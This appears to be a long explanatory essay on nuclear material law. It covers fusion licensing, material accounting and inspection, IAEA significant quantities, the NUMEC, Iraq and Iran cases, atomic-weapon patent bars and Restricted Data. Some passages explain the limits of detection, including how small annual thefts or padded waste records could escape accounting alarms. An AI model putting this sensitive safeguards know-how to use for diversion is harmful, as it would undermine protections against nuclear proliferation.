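The amount of tritium is less certain. Companies have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies at a site, or roughly 500 to 1,000 grams. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, written before the proposal came out, puts the expected stock at commercial plants below 100 grams. Either amount would need careful containment, and the NRC would require an emergency plan for the surrounding area if someone there could receive more than 1 rem, ten times the annual public limit.

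In 2023, the byproduct definition did not mention fusion. The closest wording, the 2005 text on accelerators, covered only material produced for use. That condition fits tritium fuel reasonably well, but not the steel wall of a fusion machine, which becomes radioactive as a side effect of operation. The ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law of July 2024, classed fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator and dropped the use condition for them, so the definition now covers both the fuel and the wall.

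Congress defined a fusion machine as one that can fuse nuclei and directly capture and use the products, such as heat or particles. This capability is fairly easy to check and doesn't depend on the owner's purpose. But the NRC's list of radioactive materials that need extra physical protection above certain amounts does not include tritium. The agency concedes that fusion sites may hold unlisted materials and says it would decide case by case whether they need more security.

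Fusion machines also carry some risk of weapons use. If an operator put uranium around one, its neutrons would turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Fusion research can also come close enough to weapons work to cause trouble at the patent office, as a dispute over laser fusion showed decades ago. In 2023 the commissioners asked their staff whether fusion machines needed export controls or safeguards built into the design. The 2026 proposal contains no new export requirements. The older source material category would still provide some protection, because an operator would need a licence to bring in enough uranium to surround a machine, but an operator might not apply for one.

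The NRC took comments on the proposal until 27 May 2026. NS Energy had reported that the NRC planned to publish the final rule in October 2026, but the proposal came out about nine months late. The NRC was still working on the final version in August, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), and does not appear to have issued it by early October. The legal deadline is 31 December 2027.

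Companies can get licences in the meantime, mostly from states. Mondaq's *Fusion Update NRC Publishes Proposed Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) reports that 38 of the 39 Agreement States already had authority over this kind of byproduct material in February 2026. Tennessee's fusion rule took effect on 9 June, and Massachusetts and Washington have approved fusion projects under their general rules. Once the NRC issues its final rule, Agreement States will have three years to adopt compatible rules, so a rule issued at the deadline might not apply everywhere until the end of 2030.

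## Material accounting and inspection

Plant operators use the material definitions constantly because the definitions determine what they have to count. Each operator keeps a ledger of its plutonium, enriched uranium and other listed materials, and periodically measures what is on site and compares it with the ledger. This comparison is called material accounting. Inspectors from the NRC or the IAEA check the ledger and repeat some of the measurements.

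Counting is easy at most reactors because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that stay intact. The count should match the ledger exactly, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* treats any difference as a problem to investigate. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas can't count pieces, so they weigh each container and send a sample to a laboratory, which measures how much uranium or plutonium it contains and in which isotopes. Inspectors can also hold a radiation detector against a closed container, which is quicker but less exact.

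Measuring everything again on each visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on containers they have already measured and install cameras. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recordings show nothing odd, they rely on the earlier measurement. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure the stock again, and they may never be able to reconstruct what happened in between.

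### Closing the books

The operator closes the books for a period, often a year, with one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium. It receives 400.0 kg, ships 397.3 kg (including some measured waste) and finds 120.9 kg on site at the end. Then

120.0 + 400.0 − 397.3 − 120.9 = 1.8 kg

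The 1.8 kg gap probably doesn't mean that someone has stolen plutonium. Every number in the calculation comes from an instrument, and small errors in hundreds of measurements add up. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected error for each type of plant as a standard deviation, and about two-thirds of honest results fall within one standard deviation of zero. This is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for separating plutonium from used fuel. For the plant in the example, 0.5% of 400 kg is 2 kg, so a careful and honest operator could easily have a gap of 1.8 kg.

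The inspector has to decide how big a gap should raise the alarm. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, a plant where nothing has been stolen will show a gap above 3.3 kg about one year in twenty. An alarm set at that level would detect a theft of 8 kg about 99% of the time, but a theft of 2 kg only about a quarter of the time. A thief could therefore take 2 kg a year for four years. Adding up the four annual gaps raises the chance of detection to a little under two-thirds if each year's errors are independent, because they then partly cancel out. If the errors all come from the same badly calibrated scale, the chance stays at about a quarter.

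A gap above the alarm level gives the inspector a reason to repeat measurements, look for unrecorded waste and have equipment taken apart, but it doesn't prove theft. A small gap doesn't rule out theft either, because a thief with access to the records can overstate how much material left as waste. The expected error for a separate waste store is 25%, which makes the waste records a good place to hide a loss.

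### How much is enough for a bomb

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of a nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. These quantities allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, unless 80% or more is plutonium-238 | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
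| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The agency also estimates how long a prepared bomb-maker would need to turn each material into metal components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure compounds of either one to three weeks, and plutonium in used fuel one to three months. Uranium enriched below 20% would take three to twelve months, because it needs more enrichment first. Inspectors have to visit often enough to find a loss within these times.

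Some independent analysts have argued since the 1990s that a competent designer needs far less than 8 kg of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the NRC's strictest security category begins at 2 kg. The 8 kg planning figure can be useful without being exact, but it is probably too high. Lowering it would mean admitting that inspectors fall further short of their goal at the largest plants.

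### How treaties took over the list

The IAEA's Statute dates from 1956, two years after the American Act, and its Article XX contains a very similar list. It defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and anything that contains them. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are source material, as in American law.

The differences are mostly small. Article XX names only one isotope of plutonium, but the IAEA counts any plutonium that contains that isotope, which is practically all plutonium. The standard inspection agreement excludes ore from source material, so inspectors don't need a concentration limit like the NRC's 0.05%. Under the same agreement, if the agency's Board of Governors adds a material, the addition binds only the states that accept it.

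Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all the source and special fissionable material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty defines neither term, so the inspection agreements refer to the definitions in the IAEA Statute. About 180 countries now have one of these agreements. The agreements are better evidence against the ownership explanation than anything in the American record, because the IAEA owns almost none of the material it inspects, yet operators in Japan or Brazil apply the same list as its inspectors.

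Article III also bars members from supplying listed material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under inspection. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. Exporting countries had to work out what that phrase covered, and one group of them, the Zangger Committee, published a list of items in 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device that year, published a longer list in 1978. Officials call these trigger lists because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for inspection.

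The drafters used measurements where they could. The IAEA's glossary quotes an entry on zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, from a list modelled on the suppliers' own. An exporter must report the tubes if a country buys more than 500 kg in a year and the metal contains less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons and occurs naturally with zirconium, and few buyers outside the nuclear industry would pay to remove it, so a laboratory can learn a good deal about the tubes' purpose by measuring their hafnium content. But the entry applies only to tubes especially designed or prepared for a reactor, so someone still has to judge what they were made for.

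Such judgments can go badly wrong. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and experts at the Department of Energy both knew the tubes' dimensions and alloy, but the CIA concluded that they were for enrichment centrifuges, while the department's experts thought they were a better fit for artillery rockets. The American government used the CIA's conclusion in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Investigators who went in afterwards concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

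### Missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania

The best-known failure of American material accounting happened at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). From 1957 its plant in Apollo, near Pittsburgh, turned highly enriched uranium into fuel, including fuel for the Navy. The government owned most of the uranium and lent it to the company. When the AEC took a thorough inventory in 1965, more than 90 kg remained unaccounted for after allowing for known losses. That is between three and four significant quantities.

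One explanation is that the uranium went into waste, drains, floors and machinery over eight years of careless work. The other is that somebody diverted it to Israel. Zalman Shapiro, who founded the company, had business and personal ties there, and a senior CIA official told the NRC in 1976 that the CIA believed Israel had obtained the material. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors never charged anyone, and Shapiro denied the allegation until he died in 2016. Congress's auditors reported in 1978 that they could neither confirm a diversion nor rule one out.

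Both explanations remain possible because an inventory can show how much material is missing but not where it went, and by 1965 some of the losses were years old. Investigators later traced more than half of another gap at the same plant, under new owners, to causes such as uranium embedded in the floor and contaminated work clothes. That makes the innocent explanation for the first gap more believable but doesn't prove it.

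Nobody disputed that highly enriched uranium was special nuclear material, so the definition was not at fault. As the uranium's owner, the AEC had relied on charging companies for what they lost, assuming that this would make them careful. NUMEC paid roughly a million dollars, but the uranium stayed missing. Officials had needed regular measurements to notice the loss in time. The AEC then brought in outside advisers and tightened its accounting rules.

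### Plants where the error is bigger than a bomb

Better record-keeping would have helped at Apollo, but it helps less at a very large plant because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a 1% measurement error at such plants, which gives a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

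The loss that inspectors can detect reliably is larger still. For a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation. At Rokkasho's full output, that would be 264 kg a year, or 33 significant quantities. If the operator closed the accounts every month, the monthly standard deviation would fall to about 7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Experts set the 1% figure in the 1970s and instruments have improved since, but even a 0.25% error would leave a standard deviation of 20 kg over the year.

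At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell for months before the operator found it in April 2005. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, all of which was still in the building. A discrepancy in the accounts eventually helped staff find the leak, but a competent thief would have removed the material by then.

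Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely heavily on checking the building against its design, watching the exits and monitoring the flow through pipes. These methods make it hard to carry plutonium out unseen, even though inspectors couldn't detect a modest theft by checking the annual totals. The definition of plutonium is as clear at Rokkasho as in a university laboratory, but inspectors at Rokkasho are less certain how much of it is there.

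### Iraq's second programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. It mainly used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes, as the Manhattan Project had done at Oak Ridge. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

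The old routine failed because it started from what the state declared. Inspectors could tell whether a listed drum still held its uranium, but they had no procedure for finding a plant that wasn't on the list. Iraq had broken its agreement by putting undeclared uranium through the secret equipment. The legal definition covered this, but the inspectors didn't know it was happening.

Iraq also planned to divert its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could react. The war interrupted the work, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel. Inspectors would probably have discovered the diversion through accounting, but they visited only about every six months and might have discovered it too late.

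Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines what this record might mean for checks on AI chips. He finds that inspections built around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen the system. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how inspectors could check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the resulting changes under its existing powers. Those that needed states' consent went into the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places.

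Inspectors also began wiping dust from surfaces and measuring its isotopes. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly never held any can expose a false declaration. In 1992, suppliers widened their controls by agreeing on a second list, which covered equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Iraq had bought some of this equipment without difficulty.

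The Additional Protocol is voluntary, which limits what it can achieve. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the IAEA concluded in one recent year that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. It was still assessing whether 60 others had undeclared material. Another 45 had ordinary inspection agreements but no protocol in force, and there the IAEA could confirm only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

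Baker reports no known major failures in states that had accepted both the protocol and full inspections. This is encouraging, but the record excludes any programmes that remain hidden, and a government planning to cheat has good reason not to sign the protocol.

Measurement exposed a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. Plutonium changes composition at a known rate as it ages, so inspectors could tell from samples that North Korea must have separated it several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

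### Iran's 60% uranium

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants almost daily. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the first day of the attacks. Inspectors had last visited the two plants producing this uranium on 10 and 11 June. The agency based its estimate on Iran's declarations, its own checks, and estimates from the plants' past output.

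Inspectors had verified slightly less, 432.9 kg, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The remaining 8 kg contains less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The Jerusalem Post attributes the 42 kg figure to the IAEA. By that measure, Iran's stock amounted to between ten and eleven significant quantities. Associated Press (2025) similarly reports that the stock could allow as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The IAEA estimates that it takes one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium in chemical compounds into metal parts. By mid-November 2026, IAEA inspectors had not seen the stock for seventeen months.

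Inspectors came close to regaining access in September 2025, when Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February.

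According to an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg or of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material, which is weaker than finding that it has. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station twice in the previous three months, but Iran had given them no information on the status of any other declared site.

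Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complained that the agency's June report contained less about the location than Grossi's interviews. The group said the uranium could also be in other places, including Fordow and tunnels near Natanz.

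Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report as saying that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

The plant points to a weakness in rules tied to nuclear material. Under the original reporting rule, a state normally did not have to submit the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so it could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. The IAEA later changed the rule so that states must report as soon as they decide to build. Iran stopped applying the new version in February 2021, although the agency says it remains binding.

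Centrifuges pose a similar problem because they contain no uranium when they leave the workshop. Also in February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's monitoring equipment. The IAEA reports that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made. In June 2025 the agency therefore had a good estimate of Iran's uranium but a poor one of the number of centrifuges that could enrich it further.

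Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reject the first argument, saying that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. They seem right about the law, but Iran's fear has some basis, since a government that reports where its uranium is also reveals targets to its enemies. Both sides define enriched uranium the same way, so the dispute is not about the definition.

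The IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Its Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, and it reported Iran in September 2026, fifteen months after finding the country in breach of its agreement. In November, Russia and China, which both have a veto on the Council, issued a joint statement with Iran. The three countries held that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

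## The patent bar on atomic weapons and In re Brueckner

The Atomic Energy Act's definitions also help determine which inventions can be patented. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Section 151(a) of the Act bars patents on anything "useful solely" in using special nuclear material or atomic energy in an atomic weapon. The provision appears in the United States Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010), and PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare* has the same text in a copy from the current Congress.

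The bar has less effect than one might expect, because the Act separately forbids private people to make atomic weapons. The government is the only lawful maker, and it normally has to pay when it uses a patented invention, so a patent on an atomic weapon would be useful mainly for claiming that money. In practice, section 151(a) means the government doesn't have to pay.

### Three limits on the bar

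Section 151(a) applies only if an invention uses special nuclear material or atomic energy. If Congress had named only the material, a laboratory could usually determine whether an invention met this condition. The words "or atomic energy" make the condition much broader. Because the Act counts fusion energy as atomic energy, a fusion device can meet it without containing any plutonium or enriched uranium.

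The use must also be in an atomic weapon. The Act defines this as a device using atomic energy whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A missile or other carrier that separates from the device doesn't count as part of it. The definition doesn't mention materials or explosive power, so no measurement can establish that an object is an atomic weapon. In the 1950s and 1960s, the AEC studied digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. A device built for that would work like a bomb but arguably wouldn't be an atomic weapon, because its principal purpose would be digging. Laboratory equipment too weak to damage a building might be an atomic weapon if people mainly used it to develop warheads.

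Finally, the bar applies only if the invention has no other use. A single civilian use exempts it, even if nearly all the buyers build warheads. A radiation-resistant chip designed for a warhead is patentable if it also works in a satellite.

Patent lawyers can therefore often avoid the bar by describing an invention broadly. In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein gives the example of a switch used in the first atomic bombs and patented in 1967 as a part for airborne bombs of any kind. He attributes the general wording to the Atomic Energy Act. The Manhattan Project's lawyers filed the application in January 1946, seven months before the Act passed, so they must have revised it later or had other reasons for the wording as well.

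The switch was one of about 5,600 inventions that the project's patent office recorded. The office filed some 2,100 secret applications, and Wellerstein estimates that at least 500 have since become patents. The project's leaders wanted the government to own the whole field, partly so that no scientist or contractor could use a patent to influence policy. In a longer study, *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein judges that, in hindsight, patents seem an inadequate way to control such a weapon, but notes that no other regulation existed when the project began using them.

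### What Congress dropped in 1954

The 1946 Act had a wider bar that also ruled out patents on inventions useful solely in producing fissionable material, so a chemist who found a better way to extract plutonium from used fuel couldn't patent it. A patent on an invention with other uses was valid, but it gave its owner no rights over the invention's use in producing fissionable material. Another clause removed patent rights over use in the kinds of research the Commission was supposed to promote.

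These rules would have been awkward for the private nuclear industry that Congress wanted by 1954. Because power reactors make plutonium, competitors might have been free to copy a company's patented reactor design, at least to the extent that their reactors produced plutonium. In a message of 17 February 1954, President Eisenhower asked Congress to open production to private patents. Judge Miller (1974) quotes the message in *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission* and adds that both houses' committee reports described the new Act as carrying out the message's purposes. Congress removed production from the bar and dropped the research clause.

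*Incentives & Awards*, part of a 1976 patent study from the agency that took over the AEC's research work, reports that Congress's fear of private weapons development had also abated by 1954. Legislators had begun to worry about monopoly instead, because much of the technical information was still secret and the few contractors with access to it could have patented the most valuable improvements before anyone else had a chance. The 1954 Act therefore gave the government ownership of many inventions made under its contracts and allowed the Commission to require owners of important patents to license them.

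### A patent with no force for weapons

Section 151(b) covers inventions that have both weapon and civilian uses. The inventor can get a patent, but it gives no rights "to the extent that" anyone uses the invention in an atomic weapon. A company that patented the radiation-resistant chip mentioned above could sue a satellite manufacturer for copying it, but couldn't demand a royalty from a contractor that put the chip in a warhead.

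Congress cancelled the rights that existing patents gave over weapon use and promised just compensation. People who made later inventions could instead ask the Commission for an award, and a Patent Compensation Board would consider their requests.

Section 151(b) makes the Patent Office's job easier because an examiner has to find only one use for an invention outside weapons. The examiner doesn't have to estimate how much of the invention's future use will be military, since the patent's owner and the government can argue about particular uses later.

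### Brueckner's fuel pellet

Keith Brueckner was a physicist who worked with KMS Fusion, a private company that hoped to generate power by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. The AEC said that some of this research was secret, as he recalls in Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), but his patent application stayed unclassified. The application, filed in July 1970, claimed a pellet of hydrogen fuel wrapped in uranium and then in a light metal, and a method of using it. The laser would start fusion in the fuel, and fission in the uranium would help the fuel burn more efficiently.

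The patent he eventually received, *Fuel pellets for controlled nuclear fusion*, presents the invention as a way to use a smaller laser and so reduce the cost of the whole system. It also explains that even depleted uranium would work. Neither depleted uranium nor the hydrogen fuel is special nuclear material, so a pellet might contain none. Section 151(a) could still apply to such a pellet through the words "or atomic energy".

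Weapons laboratories were also interested in laser fusion, because very small fusion explosions help them study how thermonuclear weapons work. A Patent Office examiner refused the application under section 151(a), and the office's Board of Appeals agreed. Judge Miller, who wrote the decision of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals in *In re Brueckner* (1980), sets out how the board reached its conclusion:

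1. The invention was useful solely in a fuel pellet for laser fusion.
2. The Act counts a device as an atomic weapon if its principal purpose is to develop weapons.
3. The examiner had shown that people mainly used such pellets to develop weapons, and Brueckner hadn't refuted this.
4. The pellet was therefore itself an atomic weapon, and an invention useful only in the pellet was useful only in an atomic weapon.

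The board conceded that Brueckner's arguments might be compelling if "atomic weapon" had its everyday meaning. But it considered itself bound by the definition in the Act, and it thought the words "principal purpose" ruled out an argument based on dual use.

Brueckner replied that the board had separated the word "solely" from the phrase "in an atomic weapon". The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, supported him. It argued that the board had in effect replaced "useful solely" with "principal purpose", which would make section 151(b) pointless. The department risked little by supporting him, since under section 151(b) it would owe nothing for using the pellet in weapons work. The University of Rochester also supported Brueckner. It argued that the Patent Office had no power to reject an application on this ground if the invention had any use outside atomic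 weapons, and that deciding what counted as weapons technology was the department's job.

The court reversed the refusal. It was willing to assume that the pellet met the definition of an atomic weapon, but held that the board still had to ask whether the invention was useful *solely* in one. The opinion contains very little evidence on that question. Miller wrote that the record clearly showed a use outside weapons and that the Patent Office didn't argue otherwise. The publications cited on the patent, including "Exploding Reactors for Power" and a 1969 magazine item headed "Laser for H-bomb Trigger?", give some idea of what the examiner had to consider.

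The examiner had suggested that Brueckner could solve the problem by limiting his claims to peaceful purposes. The court thought this unnecessary because section 151(b) already puts that limit into every patent of the kind. Requiring the words would only add boilerplate to every application.

Suppose weapons laboratories use seven of every ten pellets and power researchers use the other three. On the board's reading, weapons work is the principal purpose, so every pellet is a weapon and nobody can patent the design. On the court's reading, the inventor gets a patent and can enforce it against the power researchers but not the weapons laboratories.

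The court's result fits the scheme of the Act better, but the board's argument was more serious than the court acknowledged. If the pellet is an atomic weapon, a power researcher who fires a laser at one is also using atomic energy in an atomic weapon, so the pellet has no use outside weapons. The court assumed that the pellet was a weapon but did not explain how to avoid the conclusion that it has no other use. The department also overstated its case about section 151(b), which on the board's reading would still have applied to parts such as chips and switches. Its best evidence was the legislative history, which it cited to show that Congress wanted dual-use inventions to be patentable.

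Because the court only assumed that the pellet was a weapon, it didn't have to explain how to determine a device's principal purpose. The Patent Office's lawyer had argued that purpose should be judged at the time of filing. On that view, the same pellet could count as a weapon in a 1970 application but not in a 1980 one, if power research had overtaken weapons research in between.

Brueckner's patent was issued in October 1981, more than eleven years after he applied. He made no money from it, because the rights belonged to the company.

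### Piper's radiation drug

The same court had already struggled with the word "useful" in *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a case about section 152. That section gives the Commission any invention made under a contract with it or for its benefit if the invention is "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy", unless the Commission waives its claim.

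James Piper and his colleagues at the Southern Research Institute had an Army contract to make drugs that protect people from radiation. They injected mice with their compounds and exposed them to lethal doses of X-rays or gamma rays. All the untreated mice died within 30 days, while some of the treated ones survived. The 1968 patent application listed X-ray patients, space travellers and anyone on the fringes of a nuclear explosion among those who might benefit.

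The AEC directed the Patent Office to issue the patent to the Commission instead of to the inventors. Nobody disputed that the contract was for the AEC's benefit, so the remaining question was whether the drug was "useful in" producing or using nuclear material or energy. A Patent Office board decided that it was. Because the drug could protect people doing that work, the board considered it "so proximately related" to the work that section 152 applied.

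The court reversed this decision too, again in an opinion by Miller. He found the words of the statute "by no means clear" and noted that a broad enough reading would cover the nuts and bolts in a plutonium plant. He preferred a narrow reading because the 1954 Act was meant to expand private patents. He also saw no "essential or fundamental relationship" between the drug and atomic energy. The AEC's lawyer had admitted that the process of producing atomic energy is exactly the same whether or not the people nearby have taken the drug.

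In *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Chief Judge Markey agreed with the result but not with much of the reasoning. He noted that the court had never interpreted the phrase before, and he wanted to decide only the case in front of him. He wrote that the drug worked inside a body against the effects of radiation from any source, and played no part in producing or using atomic energy. He rejected the argument that an invention is "useful in" nuclear work if the work might be impossible without it, because that could be true of almost anything in some circumstances. The AEC's lawyer had conceded that a tranquilliser wouldn't qualify, even if it enabled nervous employees to do work they couldn't otherwise do.

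Dissenting in *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge Rich argued that Congress had loosened the rules in section 151, which governs what anyone may patent, but not those in section 152, which governs who owns inventions made under government contracts. Section 152 was new in 1954 and was, if anything, stricter than what came before. It also uses the word "production", which Congress had just removed from the patent bar to make it more lenient, and Rich thought it would be strange to read the same leniency into a section that contained the word.

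He was also unconvinced that the drug's passive role mattered. An umbrella does nothing until the rain arrives, but it is still useful. A reactor would run the same way without its radiation shielding, yet everyone in the case accepted that shielding was useful in nuclear work. Congress had used narrower phrases such as "of primary importance" in other sections, so he saw no reason for the court to add one here.

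Rich seems to have the better argument about what section 152 is for, and his shielding example is hard to answer. But his test has no obvious limit. He adopted the board's view that the drug was close enough to nuclear work and a tranquilliser wasn't, but gave no rule for cases in between. Markey's approach has the same weakness, since he allowed that some future invention with no direct part in nuclear work might still fall under section 152 because it was "so closely related" to it.

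The phrase also appears in parts of the Act where a narrow reading hurts inventors. Rich warned that people might lose awards for safety inventions if the court's test also applied to them. Some inventors had already been denied compensation under the 1946 Act, though for a different reason. *Fletcher v. Watson* describes a claim that failed because the Commission found that the inventions, which the claimants had explained only vaguely, were not "useful in" producing fissionable material or using it in a weapon.

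Patent Office staff now avoid deciding the question at the start. They report any application that even appears to involve atomic energy to the Department of Energy. Under the rule quoted in USPTO's *Statements to DOE and NASA* (2013), a report doesn't mean the invention falls into one of the legal categories. Applicants whose inventions may interest the department get a letter asking how they came to make the invention, with a suggested 45 days to reply. If they don't answer properly, they get a formal request with a 30-day limit, and the office treats the application as abandoned if they miss it.

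The references to nuclear material and energy are still useful, because they let the office quickly pass over nearly every application for shoes or software. But in both cases the Patent Office, the inventors and the judges disagreed about what "solely", "principal purpose" and "useful in" required, not about the chemistry or physics. A laboratory can't settle that kind of disagreement, and an applicant can influence the outcome through the choice of words, whereas describing a drum of plutonium differently doesn't change the result of an assay.

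### How often the bar has applied

Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications refused under section 151(a), and citations in court decisions are a poor substitute. OpenJurist's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* counts six decisions applying section 151, the latest from 1995, but describes its coverage of recent years as incomplete. Counsel Stack's page of the same title also lists six related decisions, but one dates from 1999, so the lists differ. Two of Counsel Stack's six don't concern nuclear technology. *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* was about a patent on a bacterium and *Juicy Whip* about a patent on a drinks dispenser, and the judges cited the bar only as an example of Congress excluding something from patents.

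*Incentives & Awards* gives the closest thing to an official figure. In the thirty years to 1976, the Patent Compensation Board took on 38 cases and decided 29. But the board also set royalties and considered awards, so these figures don't show how often examiners refused patents.

Refusals would be hard to count because the Patent Office kept almost all pending applications confidential until the end of 2000, and applicants who gave up after a refusal usually left no public record.

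The number is probably small. Most people who design nuclear weapons work for the government or its contractors, and the government can put a secrecy order on an application, which blocks the patent while it lasts. Wellerstein describes an application for uranium enrichment equipment that the Manhattan Project filed in September 1945. Officials renewed the secrecy order every year until 2003, and the patent was issued in 2004. An inventor who gets past a secrecy order can still avoid the bar by naming one plausible civilian use. The Patent Office still keeps the bar in its manual for examiners, under *Barred by Atomic Energy Act* (2022).

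## Restricted Data: information that is secret from its creation

Restricted Data is the Atomic Energy Act's category for nuclear information. It covers all data concerning three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The only exceptions are data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

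Two of the three subjects rely on the Act's list of materials, which gives the category some clear limits. Data on extracting plutonium from used fuel are included because Congress defined "produce" to include separating special nuclear material from other substances. Data on enriching silicon for computer chips are excluded unless they also show how to enrich uranium. Data about a fusion reactor that burns only hydrogen fall outside the third subject but could still concern weapons. The weapons subject depends instead on a device's principal purpose, the phrase that delayed Brueckner's patent.

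The Act covers "all data concerning" these subjects, including data that is old, vague, inaccurate, easy to find or from a private source. If a student uses only library books to work out how many centrifuges a country would need to enrich uranium for one bomb, her figures are data concerning the production of special nuclear material, even if they are wrong. The fact that most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium also fits the definition, but anyone may repeat it because officials declassified such facts long ago.

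The definition has no quantity thresholds either. The NRC can attach one duty to a gram of plutonium and another to two kilograms, but data can't be measured by weight. DOE takes the levels Top Secret, Secret and Confidential from the ordinary classification system. Its 1978 manual, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), acknowledges that the Act itself specifies no levels.

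### No official has to act

Most American secrets are classified under a presidential order, and only after an authorized official decides that the information needs protection. If a product of private research contained no classified information shared by the government, the order in force in 1980 barred officials from classifying it until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it.

Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that data fitting the definition of Restricted Data belong to the category from the moment somebody produces them, without any such decision. Strictly, officials can remove data from the category but cannot add data to it. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase appears in the Act.

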